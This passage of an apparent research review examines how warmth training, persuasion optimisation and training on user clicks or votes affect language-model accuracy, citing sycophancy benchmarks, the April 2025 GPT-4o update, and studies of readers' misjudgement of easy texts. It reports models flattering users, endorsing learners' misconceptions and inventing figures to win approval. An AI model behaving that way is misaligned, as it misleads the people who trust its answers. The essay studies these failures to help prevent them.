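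They rebuilt the data from the same source on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, another made every reply warm using the earlier study's instructions, and the third fitted the tone to the subject. They then trained three models of about 8 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families) on each version. Averaging their results over the three models gives these changes in score, in percentage points:

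| | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone fitted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

The losses are close to those in the *Nature* paper, but they are about as large with the original replies, which had no added warmth. In mathematics, the original replies lowered scores more than the warm ones did. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points with the original replies and 23 with the warm ones, while Llama lost 14 with the original replies and gained 2 with the warm ones.

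Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between the training data and the tests, which researchers call distribution shift. The training conversations are long and rambling, while the tests mostly ask single questions with one right answer. As a model adjusts to the conversations, it can lose some of its skill at answering such questions.

The cold control couldn't reliably detect whether the training conversations themselves reduced accuracy. Direct, concise replies are good practice for answering factual questions, so cold training may have offset some of the accuracy lost to the conversations. Some cold models improved, which hints that it did. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones would overstate how much warmth reduces accuracy.

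The no-tone control also has a weakness. The original replies came from an early version of ChatGPT, so having a newer model rewrite them may have improved them in ways unrelated to tone, which would hide some of the accuracy lost to warmth. Neither team ran the fairest comparison, which would have the same model rewrite every reply twice, once warmly and once in a neutral tone close to the original.

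### Matching the tone to the subject

Shi and colleagues next built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. They assigned each subject one of four tones:

- Direct for mathematics, logic and law.
- Firm for correcting users' mistakes.
- Professional for medicine and safety.
- Warm for emotional support.

A second version of the set used the warm tone throughout.

Most of the accuracy loss disappeared with both versions. Llama, for example, lost 1 point in mathematics with uniform warmth and gained 2 with fitted tones. This supports the distribution-shift explanation, but the conditions were favorable, because many of the examples came from the training portions of the question sets used for testing. A company building a friendly science tutor usually can't train it on examples that so closely match the questions it will face.

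Uniform warmth still reduced honesty. The honesty test pressures a model to contradict claims it otherwise presents as true, for instance with a request for an article proving that the Moon landings were a hoax. The table shows the percentage of honest responses.

| | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 68 | 55 | 62 |

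The test has only 125 items, so the 7-point difference between the two versions of DeepSeek could be due to chance. The differences for Llama and Qwen are too big to be due to chance.

On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the uniformly warm models did as well as the models with fitted tones, or slightly better. Fitted tones did reduce sycophancy in Llama, but only from 96% of answers to 90%. Each example's tone depended on which dataset it came from, whereas a real message may need more than one tone. For example, a patient asking whether a trial's result applies to them may want both comfort and a precise answer.

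### Can both papers be right?

I think the two studies' findings can mostly be reconciled. Shi and colleagues show that fine-tuning small models on these conversations harms them whatever the tone, so a drop in accuracy after warmth training doesn't prove that warmth caused it. They tested only models of about 8 billion parameters and used about ten times as many conversations as the *Nature* paper. The *Nature* paper's cold control covered only larger models, and the only model in that study that clearly lost general knowledge was its smallest, Llama-8b. General damage from fine-tuning may therefore explain more of the errors in small models than in large ones.

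The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. Warm models in the *Nature* study matched the originals on a multiple-choice knowledge test too. That format may not reveal the accuracy lost to warmth training, because a model that has to pick A, B, C or D cannot soften its answer.

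The reply does little to challenge the false-belief result, because Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions about politics, philosophy and research opinions, which mostly have no correct answer. They also added emotional sentences to factual questions, but only for the base models and those trained on the smaller set. Medical reasoning got worse in five of six cases, and the untrained Llama sometimes pointed people to crisis support instead of answering. But honesty improved in all six, so the emotional sentences didn't make the models less reliable in every way.

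The later paper's experiments with system prompts support the earlier *Nature* study more than the later paper's title suggests. Adding the *Nature* study's warmth instructions to the system prompt cut Llama's score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22% and on TruthfulQA from 74% to 58%. Distribution shift from fine-tuning can't have caused these drops, because the experiments involved no training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, although the marking there could count a correct answer in different words as wrong. The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped a weak model to organise its reasoning. A different prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics avoided most of the losses on the other tests.

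So warmth itself probably does reduce accuracy, at least when a developer applies it to everything, but nobody has measured how much of the 7.4 points it accounts for. The wider gap when users are sad or mistaken is harder to explain by a mismatch with the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn from human conversation that warm people avoid contradicting others. Their training method may also have encouraged this by adding validating language to the replies, since a model trained to validate people's feelings may start to validate their factual claims too.

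### Telling a model to put accuracy first

A developer might try to solve the problem by telling the model that accuracy matters most. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FIGS* on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model played the user in conversations with five messages from each side. The simulated user pressed a doubtful claim or request, or shared something personal, and adapted to the tested model's replies.

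Another model then gave each conversation two scores. The first measured sycophancy, such as giving in without new evidence or giving undeserved praise. The second measured whether the model being judged acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left personal decisions to the user. I call failures on the second score dismissive because most of them involved ignoring or misrepresenting the user's experience.

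With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy. The accuracy-first prompt reduced this in every model, by 24 to 57 percentage points. Dismissive failures became more common in all eight models, and the increase was statistically significant in five.

| Failure rate (%) | Sycophantic, ordinary prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy first | Dismissive, ordinary prompt | Dismissive, accuracy first |
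|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a third prompt, which told four models to be firm about facts and proportionately warm. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in each model without increasing dismissive failures. Gemini's sycophancy, for example, fell to 24.9%. But the researchers had adjusted the prompt by hand to score well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

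The failure rates probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that had made a DeepSeek model fail. Failures were least common in science and technology and most common in conversations about family and friends. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, because every model was tested on the same scenarios with each prompt.

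Warmth and sycophancy are similarly linked, but partly separable, inside Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal activity to turn each trait up or down. Reducing sycophancy from 85% to 46% also reduced warmth from 62% to 27%. Turning warmth up had almost no effect on sycophancy, which had little room to rise. When the researchers mathematically separated the adjustments for the two traits, they could keep sycophancy down at about 52% and bring warmth back to 43%, still well below its original level.

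*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in role-play, with more agreeable characters being more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. But models were often less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none, so giving an AI tutor a personality doesn't necessarily make it more sycophantic.

### When a learner hopes to be right

A learner writes, "I finally get it! The lamp uses up the current, so less comes out the other side. Please tell me that's right." The learner is wrong, because the lamp takes energy from the circuit, not current.

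A reply to this learner can be warm without being sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions all hold: the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for example because the model omits a correction. "Lots of people picture it that way, but the current doesn't get used up" is not sycophantic, because it corrects the learner. "What a great way to think about it!" is sycophantic if no correction follows, even though it contains no false statement about electricity. A correction can also be so soft that the learner misses it.

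Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a test around such moments. It covers 360 misconceptions in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics and computer science. A simulated student states one, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back in one of three ways. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since replaced, and graded only the tutor's reply to the pushback. The table shows how often the tutor endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction.

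| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The tutors gave in to the student in 14.1% of cases overall, 17.5% in chemistry, about 13% in physics and 10.4% in biology. The researchers did not grade the first replies, so these figures don't show how many tutors had accepted the misconception before the student pushed.

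The true rate may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude also served as judges, and GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies. The researchers reviewed the 530 cases where the judges disagreed and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 cases where the judges had agreed and found 10 more that both had missed. If that small sample is typical, the tutors were sycophantic in about 23% of cases. Language models evidently have trouble telling whether a kind reply corrects a mistake or accepts it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to train better tutors.

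Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge the argument that blunt correction can discourage learners, and that a tutor may have good reason to soften it. The dismissive replies in the FIGS study point to the same risk. A student who has struggled for hours and says they feel stupid may give up if the tutor supplies only the right answer. Kasneci and Kasneci consider tact a failure only when it leaves the student's misconception in place.

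Simpler tests measure whether a model drops a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 42,608 factual questions, nearly half of them about science and technology. On those, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.5% of the time, compared with an average of 19.5% across all topics. The rate was 11% for the easiest science questions and 47% for the hardest, so a learner is least likely to be corrected where the model's own knowledge is weak.

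The user's wording also mattered. Models yielded more to a confident user than to a hesitant one, but claiming to be an expert made little difference. The wording that swayed models most was "we think the answer is X", followed by "what do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. I suspect this overstates the problem, because X is the correct answer to the question if it is read literally. Seo and colleagues note that the wording may change the task.

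Earlier studies found the same weakness in models that are now outdated. In *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), a misleading prompt cut a small Qwen model's accuracy on school science questions from 90% to 53%, while the accuracy of a model ten times larger fell from 95% to 86%. In *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025), simulated students asked five OpenAI models about a possible answer. With the smallest model, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by about as much.

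Arvin points out that this helps students who already know the material and holds back those who don't. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) raises the same concern about longer conversations, where a model's feedback may depend on the learner's earlier mistakes without the learner knowing. Neither study followed real students long enough to show that the gap between stronger and weaker students grows.

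A learner can avoid some of this by asking an open question before offering an answer. "What happens to the current in a lamp?" contains no belief for the model's answer to confirm. But a good tutor needs to hear what the learner believes to correct it, so this learner would eventually have to say that they think the lamp uses up the current.

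## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained on its audience's reactions?

Developers can train a model to use a tone they have chosen, such as warmth, or to write more of the kinds of replies that its audience likes, clicks on or finds convincing. Researchers have tried the second approach in politics, marketing and social media. Accuracy often fell, but by very different amounts, and in some cases it rose.

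### Why a reward for pleasing can cost accuracy

Suppose a model writes two explanations of the walking trial, a reader picks one, and the developer trains the model on the winner. One draft in ten says that walking sharpens memory, which the trial never measured. Let p be the share of drafts that make this claim, and q the chance that a reader picks a false draft over a true one. Then

share of winners that make the claim = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

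The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are false. The table starts from p = 0.1 and assumes that, after each round of training, the model makes the claim exactly as often as the most recent winning drafts did.

| How often readers pick the false draft over a true one | False drafts after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 11.8% | 43% |

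If readers like the two drafts equally, the reward doesn't favor the true one. The false claim stays at 10%, and if something else in training makes it more common, the reward doesn't bring it back down. If readers slightly prefer the false draft, the claim becomes more common with every round. Readers who can spot the error and dislike it would train the model to drop the claim, but most people who need the trial explained to them can't spot it.

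Accuracy can also fall because readers like precise figures and plenty of evidence, even if they don't prefer false claims. A model that has to supply more figures and evidence will run out of facts it knows well and turn to ones it knows badly. The largest experiment on the subject points to this explanation.

### Training chatbots to change people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, report three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so the participants were 42,357 different people, all UK adults. Each participant in the main groups chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers measured the audience's reaction as a change of opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a control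 group.

GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The 81% of claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. In a sample, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The researchers trained for persuasion in two ways. First, they fine-tuned two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Second, they trained a separate reward model, a copy of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. This second method selects among the chatbot's drafts without changing the chatbot itself.

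The table shows how each method affected the Llama models and compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently.

| | Change in persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

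Selecting replies for persuasion made the Llama models about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning made them more accurate, perhaps because many of the conversations they imitated came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. So training on replies that persuaded an audience doesn't always reduce accuracy, and the quality of those replies matters. Accuracy dropped much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so they can't attribute the drop to training on reactions.

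The experiments also compared eight sets of instructions. An instruction to present lots of facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts, and appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than the simple instruction. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which new information shifted people's political views in the direction it supported, regardless of what they had believed before. A chatbot can produce such information almost instantly, and a participant in a nine-minute conversation has little chance to check it.

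The model's claims were less accurate when it had to make more of them. When instructed to use evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. For GPT-4o, this means roughly two errors in 10 claims without the instruction and nine or ten in 25 claims with it. If the first 10 of those 25 claims were 78% accurate, only about half of the other 15 were accurate.

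The errors don't seem to have persuaded anyone, and look like a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

In the conditions that a statistical model identified as most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points, and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

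Participants also tended to say they had learned more in the conditions that persuaded them more. Training a science tutor on the question "Did you learn something?" is therefore risky, because a long list of confident claims might earn a high rating whether or not they were true.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and social media users

Experiments on tens of thousands of people are expensive, so El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on simulated audiences. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

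For each source, the model produced two attempts, each with some reasoning and a text. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people who read both texts, gave their thoughts and chose one. Many of these people were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two ways of training a model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the text that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other text. In text feedback, they did the same but also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two texts. Unlike a choice alone, those comments can show which parts of a pitch appealed to people and which put them off.

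Both methods made the texts more popular in most cases. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check 1,024 new sales pitches from each model for misrepresentation. They ran the check three times and repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the average percentage of pitches GPT-4o flagged, the lowest and highest of the three checks (in brackets), and the relative change after training.

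| | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first audience | 0.91 (0.68 to 1.07) | 1.43 (1.27 to 1.66), up 57% | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.46), up 40% |
| Llama, first audience | 2.28 (1.76 to 2.54) | 2.41 (2.15 to 2.54), up 6% | 2.60 (2.54 to 2.73), up 14% |
| Qwen, second audience | 1.17 (0.98 to 1.27) | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.46), up 9% | 1.23 (1.07 to 1.46), up 6% |
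| Llama, second audience | 2.44 (2.15 to 2.83) | 2.70 (2.25 to 3.03), up 11% | 3.58 (3.22 to 4.00), up 47% |

All eight averages rose, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the lowest check result after training was higher than the highest one before it in only two of the eight cases. The counts are also small, with Qwen's 57% rise being from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15.

When Llama was trained with rejection fine-tuning, sales rose by 6.3% and misrepresentation rose by 6%. When it was trained with text feedback, misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The paper's abstract pairs the 6.3% increase in sales with the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. In two of the three checks behind the 14.0% figure, GPT-4o flagged the same share of pitches before and after training.

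The uncertainty is larger than these ranges show, because the three checks repeat only GPT-4o's judgement of the texts. Nobody repeated the training, so how much the results would vary between training runs is unknown.

The social media task is the closest to science communication, because the model had to turn a factual article into a post that would get likes. GPT-4o checked the posts for numbers that were not in the article. In El and Zou's example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a post from a model trained with text feedback gave the number as 80.

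| Percentage of posts with numbers not in the article | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first audience | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama, first audience | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Qwen, second audience | 2.70 | 2.38 | 4.79 |
| Llama, second audience | 5.86 | 4.39 | 5.66 |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. But the rate fell in five of the eight cases, including all four with Llama, even though the posts became more popular in all eight. Qwen's rate already differed between the two sets of experiments before training, at 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, which makes the smaller changes in the table hard to interpret.

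The check would also miss most of the errors that matter in science. A post that said "cures insomnia" would pass because it contains no number.

El and Zou confirmed that real people shared some of the simulated audience's tastes. In 925 choices between two pitches, people preferred the one from the trained Llama model 56% of the time. El and Zou didn't test whether the pitches gave those people false beliefs about the products.

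I think this paper shows that training on an audience's choices can increase false claims even when the model is prompted to tell the truth. It doesn't establish how often this happens or how large the increase usually is.

### When real users supply the reward

The best-documented case from a working product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

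Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Part of the problem was that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were one of the rewards in training and also one of the measures in the trial with users. If people like a fault, a model trained on their clicks can learn it, and the fault can then raise the model's score in a test based on their clicks.

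The case is weaker evidence about accuracy than about flattery, because OpenAI published no count of factual errors before and after the update. OpenAI also changed several things at once and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

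*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble with a chatbot in public use, whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality but were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so the thumbs-up prediction favoured flattery. They also tended not to give one when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. A bias against questions would be bad for a tutor, which often needs to ask what a learner already believes.

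*PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos. People are much more likely to click when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number. The developers warn that a model trained directly on clicks can learn to add names and numbers whether or not they match the video, and for now they have decided not to train it that way. People also responded to specific details in the persuasion experiments, and a model can invent such details more easily than it can find real ones.

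*KARMA* (2026) provides the most direct measurement with real reactions. It trained models on karma, the score that Reddit users give one another by voting. After the version of this training that the paper labels benign, all five models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, but their scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed. The warm models showed the same pattern.

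Those comparisons are with the models before fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from training on Reddit posts at all, regardless of their karma. The warmth experiments had the same problem. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Models and people disagree about what is engaging

Instead of training a model on clicks, a developer could tell it to be engaging. The result depends on how the model interprets that instruction.

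Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes, so answers to a popular question were not compared with answers to an obscure one. They asked models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) to write answers aimed at each level, and scored every answer for logic, emotion and expression.

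In answers meant to be more engaging, the models added claims, evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Real votes were more closely associated with emotion and memorable wording, and answers with more explicit reasoning did very slightly worse. A formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the models' answers picked the most popular of four real answers 24% to 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would (25%).

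For explaining science, relying on a model's mistaken idea of what engages readers may be safer than training it on real votes or clicks. A reader who asks for a livelier account of the walking trial and gets an extra paragraph on why it needed a control group has at least learned something. Training on real reactions would give the model more incentive to write about the misery of lying awake.

That is an inference, because the comparison covered style and popularity, not accuracy. Two of the earlier findings count against it. Extra claims lowered accuracy in the persuasion experiments, so a model that adds evidence to be engaging may add errors too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a language model simulated the audience's preferences, yet Qwen still learned to put more invented numbers in its posts.

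Zhang and colleagues also made the models' answers more appealing without training on votes. They had a model find over-explained passages and rewrite them while keeping the facts and position the same. People preferred the results to comparable real answers in 67% of choices, and checks suggested that the facts were mostly unchanged. But the passages marked for rewriting included causal explanations and numbered steps, which may bore casual Reddit readers but are often what people want from a science lesson.

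### How far is this from teaching science?

The results are probably worse than they would be for a tutor, because persuasion differs from teaching. The models in the political experiments had a conclusion to defend even before training, so a doubtful fact that supported it was useful. A tutor explaining the walking trial has no side to take and can work from the paper itself, whereas the political models had to rely on memory.

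In another respect, explanations for laypeople may be harder to keep accurate than sales pitches, because readers are less likely to discover a false claim. A customer who buys a phone case because the pitch said it was silicone will find out when it arrives, and can leave a bad review. But a reader who is told that evening walks sharpen the memory will probably never learn that the trial didn't measure it, so their thumbs-up stays in the training data. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they have outside knowledge that simulated users lack, but a layperson reading about an unfamiliar trial has very little of that knowledge.

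No published study appears to have trained a science explainer on its readers' interest, ratings or clicks and then measured its accuracy. In the closest work, *CWF*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead built a test that scores popular science writing for accuracy and for how well it suits its audience. They warn that adapting a text to its readers often simplifies it in ways that distort the facts, but suiting an audience is different from holding its attention.

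Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, came closer by training a small model to write science news that people learn from. They used a language model to simulate readers who answered questions about a study, read an article on it and then answered the same questions from memory. They fine-tuned the small model on the articles that had raised the simulated readers' scores, then tested it on people against an automated writing system built on the same base model.

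Readers of the trained model's articles answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for the other system. They achieved 78% of the possible improvement, compared with 72%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People also preferred the trained model's articles in 87% of comparisons. When they could see the original abstract, they rated these articles higher overall, with the biggest advantage in accuracy.

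So a model can learn from a simulated audience without any visible loss of accuracy, at least when it is rewarded for how much the audience learns. But study participants rated accuracy by comparing an article with an abstract, and they might have missed the subtle overstatements that trained coders look for. The competing system did not have the same fine-tuning, so the improvement may come partly from the fine-tuning and not from selecting articles that taught more. Soós and colleagues warn that rewarding correct answers could lead a model to sacrifice nuance and scientific caution.

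The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could have a model write several explanations of each of a few hundred studies and ask laypeople which they found most interesting. They would train one copy of the model on the favourites and another on a random selection from the same drafts. Experts would then check the accuracy of new explanations from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each one. The second copy is needed because fine-tuning can lower accuracy by itself, so only a difference between the two copies would show the effect of readers' preferences.

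## Can readers tell when a pleasing explanation has misled them?

The evidence suggests that readers notice when a text is hard to follow but are much worse at noticing when an easy text has taught them little or misled them. This matters for training a model with laypeople's ratings as the reward. Laypeople who can't check a claim about a clinical trial could still give useful ratings if they noticed that an explanation skipped a step or that they hadn't understood it.

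### Easy texts make readers surer of their own judgement

The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues have run a series of experiments on what they call the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an early one, in which laypeople read short arguments for medical claims that either used many technical terms or translated them into everyday words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgement of it more and were less keen to ask an expert, although the medical question was no simpler.

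*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes another of these studies, which used real articles. Scharrer's team gave 73 Germans four scenarios in which a friend with a health problem wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two scenarios came with an article written for experts and two with one from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. People found both kinds credible, but after the popular articles they agreed more with the claim and felt less need to consult an expert. The researchers suggest, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, that simple accounts give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture". The experiment that changed only the terms is a cleaner test of the effect of difficulty, because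 real articles also differ in other ways.

The 2021 study was about readers who already have an opinion. Its participants were 43 German students who strongly believed that people cause climate change. Each read one easy and one difficult text that attributed climate change to a human cause, such as methane emissions, and one of each that attributed it to a natural cause, such as changes in the sun's activity.

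| Average out of 7 | Human cause, easy | Human cause, difficult | Natural cause, easy | Natural cause, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording made a significant difference only when the claim fitted what the students already believed. Readers seem to be cautious about claims that contradict their beliefs, however easy the wording is. This caution offers some protection, but not to someone who asks a chatbot about a subject on which they have no opinion. The earlier experiments found the effect in that situation.

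The easy text barely changed students' agreement that people cause climate change, which was 5.58 before reading and 5.63 afterwards. With the difficult text, agreement fell from 5.30 to 4.79. Since people do cause climate change, only the difficult text made readers' views less accurate. The easiness effect is a difference between two texts, so it may arise because readers misjudge either one.

The students were also more likely to notice how easy or hard a text was to understand when it was difficult. Over a third mentioned this when explaining their judgements of difficult texts, compared with only 7% to 14% for easy texts.

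The effect also appears in video. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students four animated summaries of psychology studies, in either plain or academic language. Students who watched the plain versions rated the studies as more credible (5.16 versus 4.56 out of 7) and felt better able to evaluate them (3.52 versus 3.11). They were not significantly more ready to make a decision without further information.

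Some of the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it, but it made no difference. Salzmann and colleagues list earlier attempts that did only a little better. Telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial, or that fact-checkers disputed the claim, weakened parts of the effect but did not remove it. They also cite experiments with the opposite result, in which laypeople gave more credit to texts with references and details of the method.

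None of this quite proves overconfidence, which *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* measures as average confidence minus average accuracy. The easiness experiments report only confidence, and readers of an easy text may feel surer partly because they have understood more. Even the students who saw the plain videos rated their ability to evaluate the studies below the midpoint of the scale. Still, readers seem to take understanding a passage as a sign that they can judge whether it is right, and understanding alone is not enough for that.

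### Brain scans that explain nothing

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether people can recognise a bad explanation when it contains something impressive. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it (described in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*).

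One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This adds nothing to either explanation, because it doesn't explain why the circuitry would produce the mistake.

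The study tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes other experiments by Weisberg's group, including one in which people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical jargon.

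Later studies of the effect have had mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate it and a related effect of brain images had mostly failed. In their own experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when a study's result agreed with their beliefs and criticised the same study when it didn't. A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments and 13,800 people found a mild effect on laypeople.

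Väth and colleagues added two tests. In lectures over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Average rating | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

In this test, the brain scans barely raised readers' opinion of the bad explanation and lowered their opinion of the good one, much as they had with Weisberg's experts. But the test used only one example, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In the second test, 430 people online rated explanations of 18 findings. People at every level of expertise preferred the good explanations, though by a surprisingly small margin, and the neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise.

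Laypeople can recognise a better explanation to some extent, but an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience can hide part of the difference. Other features can have this effect too. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes, or merely name the phenomenon. A language model can easily produce explanations with all of these features, and training it on readers' satisfaction would reinforce them.

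### Equal ratings, unequal understanding

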